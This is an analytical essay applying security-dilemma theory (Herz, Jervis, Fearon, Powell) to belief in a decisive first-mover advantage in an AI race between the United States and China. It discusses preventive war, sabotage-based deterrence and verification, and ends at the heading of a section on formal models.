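# Belief in a Decisive First-Mover Advantage and the AI Security Dilemma

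## The security dilemma and the idea of a decisive lead in AI

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since 1950 to explain how countries that don't want war can still arm against each other and sometimes end up fighting. The idea now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers hold that the first country to build a powerful enough AI could dominate every other country. If leaders in the United States and China come to believe this, each country has a reason to hurry, even if it only wants to avoid being dominated.

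Suppose two states want only to be safe, and each has enough nuclear weapons to make an attack on it suicidal. Advisers then tell both governments that engineers may soon build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. They add that the first state to have it could find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before the other could fire them.

Both governments might prefer that nobody build AI capable of disarming a rival. If both waited, they would keep what they have, but a government that waited alone would lose the weapons that kept it safe and could not then correct its mistake. A promise from the rival offers little protection, because the rival would have nothing to fear from breaking it once it was ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself today not to exploit power it will hold later. Trusting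 the rival's present leaders doesn't settle the matter either, since they will one day leave office. So one government starts a project purely as a precaution. The other sees a project that could disarm it, cannot tell whether it is defensive, and speeds up its own. The first government then sees this response as evidence of the hostility it feared.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, describes two versions of this dilemma. In the milder one, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory. In the harsher one, both states race even though they accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. The model also includes a case in which both states find it rational to pause, so a race is not inevitable. The outcome depends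 heavily on the size of the winner's advantage.

### Where the idea of a security dilemma comes from

John Herz, a German political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the problem to groups living alongside each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the rest more insecure, they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on." Herz wrote in the first years of the atomic age and regarded the standoff of his own day as an extreme case of a very old problem.

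The British historian Herbert Butterfield had much the same idea at the same time. In a lecture published as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he said, a historian often finds that each side was half in the right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that "a terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes.

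Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, divide the dilemma into two steps. A government must first interpret what its rival is doing and then decide how to respond. Interpretation is hard because most weapons can serve attack as well as defence and because no government can fully know what another is thinking. A government that responds with force to a rival that was only protecting itself creates hostility that neither side intended, while one that trusts a rival that meant harm exposes itself to coercion. Booth and Wheeler use "security dilemma" for the choice itself and "security paradox" for the resulting spiral of hostility. AI probably makes interpretation even harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that the available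 assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

The two founders of the idea, Butterfield and Herz, disagreed about whether adversaries could escape the security dilemma. As Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their mutual suspicion. Herz thought that two adversaries could each come to see the other's apparent hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. According to the essay *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), Butterfield thought the tragedy was that states go to war believing falsehoods.

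Butterfield meant falsehoods about the other side's intentions. A belief about technology drives the two states in the example, and it can do damage even between governments that read each other correctly. Each may know that the other is frightened and means no harm today, and still not dare to come second. Robert Jervis's later theory considered technology, and leaders' beliefs about it, alongside intentions. One might therefore try to correct both what each side thinks the other wants and what both sides think the technology can do.

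### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Writers on this subject use several terms for powerful AI, not always consistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions differ on how capable those humans must be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at the median human, whereas Rendall and colleagues set it at the most competent ones. Superintelligence is well beyond either level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the term, defined it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every domain that matters, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which paraphrases that definition, criticizes the literature for often treating AGI and superintelligence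 as the same thing.

The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters in a contest between states. An AI that matches a capable human is useful to an army, but it is not obvious why having it six months early should decide the contest. The usual argument that it would relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. Whoever reaches AGI first may then reach superintelligence soon after, while the rival is still some way behind. Without such an explosion, a lead in AGI may not become decisive.

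Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The term leaves open whether the change comes from one very clever system or many moderately clever ones. That makes it useful here, because a rival government has to fear the effect on economies and armies, whichever kind of system causes it.

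Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that the advantage is relative, so a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, which the United States and Russia could already inflict on each other without either being able to dominate, since the holder may also have to be safe from every counterattack.

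Great superiority can also fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was clearly the stronger side but failed to get the political outcome it fought for. He also notes that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz takes them to mean much the same thing as Bostrom. That seems right for Aschenbrenner, but Amodei's phrase could mean something weaker. The difference matters if it leaves a rival able to retaliate.

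A leader who believes in a decisive lead expects, perhaps wrongly, that whoever reaches transformative AI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Disarming a rival and outpacing it for good

That belief combines two claims, and Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) makes both. The first is that superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would infiltrate and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. The second is that a state trailing by a few months could find itself "permanently left behind". Billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and automated factories would speed up production in a similar way.

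Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical example. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The war illustrates how a lead can outclass an army in the field, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show whether a lead can remove a nuclear deterrent. For that, the essay needs its separate argument about submarines and drones. That argument is a sketch of what might be possible, and Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow things down.

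Either promise could hold without the other. A country might stay ahead permanently, growing richer and better armed every year, while its rival stayed safe from attack because it had a few submarines that nobody could find. Or a country might be able to disarm its rival for only some months, until the rival copied the technology. Whether a leader in AI could disarm a nuclear rival depends on things like hiding places and countermeasures, while whether its lead could last depends on theft, imitation and the supply of computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that slow progress in robotics would hold back the making of new weapons and that weak security at the AI companies could let rivals catch up.

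How a state that fears a rival's lead in AI should behave depends on what it believes the lead would give the rival. A state that expects only to fall behind economically has years to adapt, bargain or find allies, but one that expects to lose its deterrent has only until the rival finishes developing the technology.

### Getting the technology first and striking first

"First-mover advantage" has a second ambiguity. It can mean what a state gains by acquiring a technology before its rival, or what it gains by attacking before its rival does. A state could benefit enormously from having AGI a year early and never have a reason to attack anyone. Conversely, two states with identical arsenals may each be tempted to attack first if a first strike would destroy most of the other's weapons on the ground.

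With AI, the two advantages are connected. The promise of disarmament is that the first state to acquire superintelligence will then be able to strike first without suffering retaliation. A lagging state that believes this has a motive to attack before the leader finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that governments in a race to AGI would consider sabotage and even physical attack to avoid subjection. Mateusz argues that even a state that thinks it will probably win might strike to bring its chance of losing closer to zero.

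He calls such a strike pre-emptive, but in international relations an attack made now because the rival is likely to be stronger later is usually called preventive. A pre-emptive attack is one made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. One can quickly lead to the other, since a government that expects a preventive attack on its data centres has a reason to strike first.

It is unclear how likely any of this is between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as training a computer program. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

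### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about an AI race often fail to separate whether a decisive advantage is real, whether leaders believe in it, and what that belief leads them to do. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues against relying on an arms-control treaty. He reasons that if both governments take AI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also realize that military predominance is at stake. Each will then be tempted to break out of any agreement and fear that the other side will, which makes the agreement unstable. His argument depends on three claims that a reader could accept or reject separately: that the advantage is real, or at least looks real; that leaders in both capitals will come to see it; and that they will then race.

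Whether the advantage is real depends on facts about machines, weapons and economies. Mateusz distinguishes three claims. The first is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that the United States could build that AI in the present situation, and soon enough to justify the cost. The third is that racing is the best policy once one allows for how rivals would react. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that pursuing such an AI is a mistake.

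Evidence that leaders believe in a decisive advantage has to come from what they say and do, not from whether the advantage exists. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. They also suspect that this complacency, whatever other harm it does, may lower the risk of preventive war. If they are right, the advantage could be real without frightening anyone.

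Belief in a decisive lead may not cause a country to race for it. A president might be convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world and still do little about it, because the budget is tight or an election is near. Or the president might seek an agreement instead of racing, which is the usual response, reasoning that a prize that large is too dangerous for anyone to win.

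Missile defence shows how a false belief can matter as much as a true one. George W. Bush's administration said that its planned missile shield would protect the United States against a limited attack by countries such as Iran and North Korea. Booth and Wheeler describe how critics, including some in potential target countries, thought the United States could destroy most of an enemy's arsenal in a surprise attack and then use the shield to stop the few missiles fired back. Even if the shield could never have done this, a Russian planner who feared that it might would still have had reason to build more missiles, or to keep the existing ones ready for a faster launch. The new missiles would have alarmed Washington just as much as if the fear had been sound.

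The same goes for AI. Even unjustified worries about a disarming strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, Rendall and colleagues write. Somebody may win the race if the belief is true, but if it is false, Mateusz argues, two countries could spend years racing towards an advantage that doesn't exist and arrive at something like the Cold War standoff, with neither able to disarm the other and both holding more destructive weapons than when they started.

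## Theory: how belief in a decisive lead makes defensive states race

States have never had a government above them, yet they don't spend all their time racing or fighting. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the dilemma's severity varies greatly with technology, geography and what leaders believe about both. His scheme helps explain why belief in a decisive AI lead might be so dangerous. But he designed it mainly for weapons that both sides already had, so explaining the effects of a lead that one side expects to gain in the future also requires later theories about shifts in power.

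### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Attackers have it when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell weapons and policies meant for attack from those meant for defence. Where they can, a state that only wants protection can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Combining the variables gives four possible worlds, and Jervis described a nuclear version of each.

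| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A milder dilemma: both sides can be fairly safe at once. Nuclear version: both rely on well-protected land-based missiles. |
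| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Nuclear version: both rely on missile submarines, but each can hunt down the other's. | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: both rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons give defenders the advantage as long as the victim of an attack can retaliate, even though no country can reliably defend its cities against a large nuclear attack. Attacking then makes no sense, both sides can be secure at once, and neither has to answer every increase in the other's arsenal. This security was also fairly cheap. When he wrote, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

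An AI that could find submarines and shoot down missiles would take that security away. Other states would also struggle to know why a government wanted such an AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributing to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argue that civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, and that any inspection close enough to tell them apart would expose industrial and military secrets. If they are right, a disarming lead in AI belongs in the top left-hand corner of the table.

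Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from civilian AI, so rivals could verify a promise not to start one. That seems doubtful while commercial developers, as Kreps notes, lead much of the most advanced work. Even an inspector who found such a project couldn't tell whether its owner wanted protection or conquest. Jervis observed that governments can overlook this problem. A state that knows it would never attack, he wrote, is likely to assume that developing ways to hunt a rival's submarines won't make the rival feel threatened.

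### Why a decisive lead is closer to a shift in power

The situation still differs somewhat from the top left-hand corner, where both states have weapons that reward the attacker and either could gain by striking today. A decisive lead in AI would belong to only one state, and only in the future. Until then, neither side can use AI to disarm the other, and the nuclear balance may be as stable as it ever was. But one government, or both, now expects to be at the other's mercy later.

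The remedies differ too. Vulnerable bombers and missiles were dangerous because each side could gain by destroying the other's first, and once strategists understood this, governments had good reason to replace them with better-protected ones. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may see no such remedy, because it believes the rival's AI will find or defeat any weapons the government builds. It has to judge how large the shift in power will be, how quickly it will come, and whether the rival could bind itself not to exploit it.

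Jervis separated two questions about the attacker's advantage. States have reason to race in peacetime if a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, and reason to attack in a crisis if striking first with the forces they already have gives them an advantage. Belief in a decisive lead can create both problems. Between the peacetime race and the crisis, the state that is behind may also want to attack before it falls further back.

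### Racing to acquire the technology

Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive that harm can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, but one that could not has to act before it knows.

When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough for it to live with a Soviet lead. Supporters said that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

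A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive is in the same position as the hydrogen bomb's supporters were. It can't safely wait for proof that its rival is racing, because the proof may arrive too late to be useful.

A government reasoning this way can easily overlook the option of both sides holding back. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum argued that if only Britain built a railway, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be in the same position as before. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would.

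The simplest argument for racing to superintelligence also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds it. The only outcomes in it are an American victory and a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner does consider that possibility, but he thinks any agreement not to build superintelligence would collapse.

A government that doubts the lead would be decisive expects to lose less by coming second. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could ignore minor upheavals on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs, which made those countries less secure. A government that expects second place in AI to mean a few difficult years of catching up is in something like Britain's position.

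Such a government might even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China's leaders might choose to be fast followers. They would let American companies develop the technology first, use espionage to get what results they could, and count on using AI better. Attacking the American laboratories would then make little sense, since China would be destroying what it hoped to copy.

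A government that doubts a lead would be decisive can ease the race even if its rival doesn't share that doubt, because it builds less and gives the rival less to fear. But it takes a risk, because its doubt may be mistaken or the rival may really want to dominate. Jervis warned that people who are alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender. He thought this mistake had contributed to Britain's policy towards Hitler.

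### Attacking before the rival finishes

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to lie about it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

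The second reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side misunderstands the other. In Fearon's examples, the two states know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so diplomacy that only reduced suspicion would not be enough. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the approach of superintelligence and presents the commitment problem as the more serious.

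Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this problem leads to war. Suppose that a rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and that its chance is about to increase by Δ. War would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are disputing. To keep the peace, the rising state must promise the declining one at least as much as it could expect to get by fighting now. But the rising state will want to go back on that promise once it is stronger, and the declining state knows it. If both care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

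Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, fighting now is worthwhile only if the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of them, no shift is large enough, since a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

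The formula assumes that a war fought later would be as destructive as a war fought now. Under that assumption, it rules out preventive war between nuclear powers, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of anything worth disputing. A decisive lead would change the assumption. If the leader could disarm its rival without loss to itself, it would have no need to leave the rival anything. The declining state would then do better by attacking now, even if the war destroyed almost everything in dispute, as long as it had some chance of success and gave enough weight to the future. A belief that the leader could disarm its rival is therefore much more dangerous than a belief that the leader will merely be stronger.

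The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell compares how much power shifts in each period with how much the two sides save by not fighting. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make a series of concessions, each large enough to keep the peace until the next. When it shifts all at once, nothing the rising state can offer now will make up for what it will be able to take later. A government that expects AI to improve gradually therefore has less reason to attack than one that expects an intelligence explosion, even if both expect the rival to end up equally far ahead.

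Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon found that states can settle such disputes peacefully if each small concession changes the balance of power only a little. Powell showed that bargaining can break down if one concession shifts it sharply, as when the concession includes a mountain pass. Advanced computer chips might be a modern case. If leaders think that AI capability grows smoothly with computing power, they can bargain over how many chips each side gets. But if they think that some number of chips would set off an intelligence explosion, they may refuse any deal that brings the rival closer to that number.

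Partial doubt can be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, so the threshold for attacking is 25 points. A government that is certain its rival is about to gain 50 points attacks. If it gives that prediction only a 40 per cent chance of being right, it expects the rival to gain 20 points on average, and holds back. The lagging state itself must have the doubt; scepticism inside the leading country affects its decision only if it hears of that scepticism and finds it credible.

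### Fear of attack in a crisis

A state may also attack because it thinks the other side is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small fear of this kind could feed on itself. Each side thinks there is a slight chance that the other will attack. Each also knows that the other has the same fear and might strike because of it, which makes an attack more likely still. Schelling wanted to know whether this "multiplier" could trap two rational players who both understood what was happening.

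Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce the peace, they may be unable to keep it. Powell shows that this is also a commitment problem about shifting power, because a state that keeps negotiating passes the chance to strike first to its opponent. In his model, peace breaks down when the advantage of striking first is large enough relative to the cost of war. The formula is the same as for preventive attack, with the gain from striking first in place of Δ.

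Two states with secure second strikes gain almost nothing by attacking first, so neither has much reason to fear that the other will. But suppose China's leaders believe American AI has made real progress in tracking their submarines and mobile missiles, even though it may not have found any. In a crisis over Taiwan, they order their forces to prepare to launch faster, so that a first strike wouldn't destroy them. American officials see the preparations and can't tell whether they are defensive. If those officials also believe an American first strike might succeed, they have a reason to consider one, and China's leaders know this.

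Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack, and they describe several ways AI might make such a crisis worse. A government might enter a confrontation unaware that the other side had already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack, so both sides might expect to win. A weaker state that feared losing its forces might automate the decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Leaders would also have to judge large amounts of AI-generated information under great time pressure.

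Leaders' ignorance of their own vulnerability can sometimes make a situation safer. Jervis remarked that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their own nuclear forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

To prevent this kind of war, both governments need to doubt that AI gives a decisive advantage, and each needs to know that the other doubts it. A government that privately thinks AI could never disarm anyone may still fear a rival that thinks it could, and may also fear that the rival suspects it of believing the same.

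Jervis argued that nuclear superiority matters in a confrontation if either side believes it does, because the side with more missiles will then expect the other to back down. He thought the side with fewer could remove most of this advantage by making it clear that it saw no meaningful difference. Something similar might work for AI, but a state can convincingly say that it isn't afraid of its rival's AI only if it has good reason to think its own forces would survive.

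### Whether ambiguity or clarity is more dangerous

Jervis wrote that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Mueller applies this to AI. He argues that leaders' beliefs about how fast countries are approaching AGI, and about what happens when one of them gets there, matter more for deterrence and stability than the reality. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In Mueller's account, leaders who feared this anyway might attack to prevent it.

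Mueller also thinks that an AI race would lead to war only if AI made leaders more interested in using force and if deterrence then failed. He sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI than in others, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He therefore advises the country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is insecure about it. He admits that the American government would have trouble following this advice, because its voice is small compared with those of companies and individuals who have strong reasons to make big promises to attract investment.

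The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how capable the other side's systems are or how the other side intends to use them, so governments assume the worst and miscalculate. She concludes that faster development might be safer, provided that the main countries and companies can follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. AGI might then help them understand each other, for instance by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

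Ambiguity is surely part of the problem, and it contributes heavily to preemption because governments in a crisis often misread defensive preparations. But Kreps's remedy could make preventive attack more likely. If the lead is decisive, or both sides think it is, a lagging state with good information knows exactly how little time it has. Faster development also makes the shift in power more sudden, and sudden shifts make bargaining fail in Powell's model.

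Powell gives a historical example of greater certainty about an adversary's aims leading to war. Britain was very uncertain about what Hitler wanted for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. War came after Britain had grown more confident about his aims, because it then knew that it was unwilling to satisfy them.

Kreps's proposal therefore depends on what the transparency reveals. Test results that showed two countries close together, or showed AI falling well short of what is needed to find submarines, would calm both countries. Results that showed one country pulling away might alarm them. Openness, like restraint, is also risky for a country that tries it alone. Kreps acknowledges that a country that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage.

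### If the belief is true

Suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that both governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would then be self-defeating, even though it may seem obvious that each government should race.

According to this argument, a decisive advantage would require the new AI to overcome nuclear deterrence and to bring a very rapid jump in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. But a rival that understood this would regard the project as a threat to its existence. It would try to steal the technology or, if it couldn't, to stop the project by force, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that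 secrecy would help little, because rivals could watch energy use and the movements of leading researchers.

Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, so there would be little reason to race against them. The country might deceive its rivals about its progress, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work. Or the rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

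A country that avoided war would still face two other dangers. The sudden progress that made the lead decisive would leave very little time to learn how to control the AI. And a system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it similar power over their own country's courts, legislature and armed forces.

The part of this argument about war is strongest as a demand for consistency. Anyone who thinks the United States could not tolerate a Chinese superintelligence should expect China to feel the same way about an American one. But the list of situations omits one in which a rival understands the threat, sees that it is losing, and still doesn't attack because it fears retaliation or doubts an attack would work. The assumptions show that the rival has a motive to respond, but not that any response would do it more good than harm.

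Katzke and Futerman also conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. In game theory this is a trust dilemma, like that of the hunters in Jervis's article, who will catch a stag if they all keep to their posts but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. Restraint might take a lot of trust. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead.

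AI Frontiers argues that states will tolerate more imperfect verification the worse a race would be. But believing in a decisive lead also makes it worse to be the only one who kept the agreement, which should make governments demand better verification. Which effect is stronger depends on how much they fear the race itself, including the loss of control over AI, and how much they fear losing the race. Leaders who believed in a decisive advantage but worried little about losing control would not be in a trust dilemma, because they would want to race even if they expected their rival to hold back.

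### Would a healthy lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner responds to worries about safety by arguing that a large lead makes a race safer. If two countries are nearly level, neither can pause when its AI behaves strangely, but a country that is comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to make the system safe. This is a sensible point about the country in front, and it explains why somebody who fears losing control of AI might still want the United States to hurry.

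A rival that knows it is far behind has the strongest motive to steal the technology or attack, and a leader that slows down to work on safety gives that rival more time to do either. So a lead leaves time for safety work only if it is large and secure against theft, and if the rival tolerates it. If espionage can close the gap, as Katzke and Futerman suspect, the leader may have much less time than it thought.

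A healthy lead is easier to imagine if states believe less strongly that the advantage would be decisive. A rival that expected to end up poorer and less influential, but still safe, might well let the leader take its time. But Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on the claim that coming second would be disastrous.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect the lagging state's response to keep the peace. They argue that if every great power knows its rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none has much reason to make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Here the belief in a decisive lead would help prevent a race for dominance, because it would make the threat of sabotage credible.

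For this to work, states would have to recognize a bid for dominance in time and be able to stop it. Both are uncertain. If civilian and military AI look alike, a government can't easily tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, and might attack the wrong one. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a bid for dominance. American AI development is also spread across many companies and sites. Mueller points out that deliberately leaving American AI open to attack, as one proposal suggests doing to reassure rivals, would be physically difficult because of its scale and redundancy, and politically difficult because it is privately owned.

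Mueller's analysis also suggests that threats of punishment might not deter sabotage. The victim may be unable to prove who did it, and a country that is losing the race might gladly accept retaliation against its own AI programme in exchange for damaging a more advanced one. Some sabotage is therefore quite likely, but a leading country that expects it to cause only minor delays will carry on.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear power can hold its threat in reserve indefinitely and carry it out only after an attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival's project succeeds, when it still can't be sure that the project is what it fears. Both governments would have to keep asking whether it was time to act. The arrangement would also conflict with Mueller's advice to play down the military potential of AGI, since a state that was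 not alarmed would have no reason to threaten sabotage. If both sides came to doubt the decisive advantage, the threat would weaken, but they would also have much less need for it.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who studied the question for RAND in 2025, doubt that a preventive attack is likely, and with good reason. China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Mueller thinks that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because the damage they would do is so obvious. An attack on a few data centres might achieve little. The attacker would also be taking an enormous risk based on a forecast about a technology that didn't yet exist.

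These reasons to doubt a large, open attack apply less to sabotage, assassination or cyberattacks, which cost little and which the attacker could hope to deny. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might think, perhaps wrongly, that it could keep even a military strike limited. Desperate states sometimes take gambles that look foolish to others, and Mueller compares China, if it faced decisive defeat in the AI race, with Japan in 1941. Rendall and colleagues add that the two countries already have a dangerous dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that would never start a war over a training run might be readier to fight over Taiwan if it thought it was losing the AI race.

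An open preventive war over AI alone therefore seems unlikely, while covert attacks seem considerably more plausible. The risk of open war would be greater if the lagging state believed its nuclear forces would soon be useless, because it would then be weighing the danger of war against the loss of the deterrent that had kept it safe.

### Can anyone measure the attacker's advantage?

Several scholars reject the theory behind Jervis's table. Keir Lieber has argued that technology seldom determines whether attack or defence is easier, and Stephen Biddle has argued that how armies use their forces matters more than which weapons they have. If they are right, neither attack nor defence may have a general advantage for leaders to perceive. Most weapons are also useful for both attack and defence, so few cases would fall in the bottom row of the table, where offensive and defensive postures can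 be told apart.

Jervis had already conceded much of this. He wrote that many cases are difficult to judge and that there is no simple way to determine whether attack or defence is dominant. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the first analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage to defenders. Later study cast doubt on this, and Jervis thought no firm judgement was possible. If experts can't agree after a war, leaders are unlikely to measure the balance accurately before one, especially for AI-designed weapons that don't exist yet.

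This is a serious problem for any theory that predicts war from the true balance between attack and defence, but less serious for a theory about belief. Leaders can act on a mistaken idea of the balance, as they did before 1914, and an advantage that nobody can measure is easy to misjudge. Powell's argument about preventive attack requires only that one state expect the other to be much stronger soon, so it doesn't depend on the distinction between attack and defence.

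However, the objection makes the theory harder to test. If researchers infer from a country's racing that its leaders believed in a decisive lead, and then use that belief to explain the race, their reasoning is circular. They need separate evidence of what the leaders thought, such as private discussions or decisions that make sense only if the leaders held that belief.

### Would states compete anyway?

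Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, would say that belief in a decisive lead hardly matters. They argue that because no state can be sure of another's intentions, a state is safest when it is the most powerful in the system, so great powers will seek every advantage they can get without unacceptable sacrifice. On this view, the United States and China would compete over AI whether or not they thought it decisive, much as they compete over ships and semiconductors. Katzke and Futerman avoid this dispute by assuming that states mainly want to survive.

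But states under the same anarchy have behaved differently. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Each gave up some of its ability to attack the other because the agreement left it better able to defend itself. Their restraint is hard to explain if great powers always take whatever advantage they can. An offensive realist could answer that the agreement didn't last. Japan later set out to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and by 1941 neither country could protect its possessions without threatening the other's.

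Offensive realists may well be right that states would keep competing over AI even if they doubted the decisive advantage. AI would still offer profits and better weapons. But even a state that wants as much power as possible has to decide how much to spend on AI, how far to cut corners on safety and whether to risk a war. It has less reason to take such risks for an advantage that its rival could survive and eventually match.

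## Formal models: how much belief makes racing the best choice

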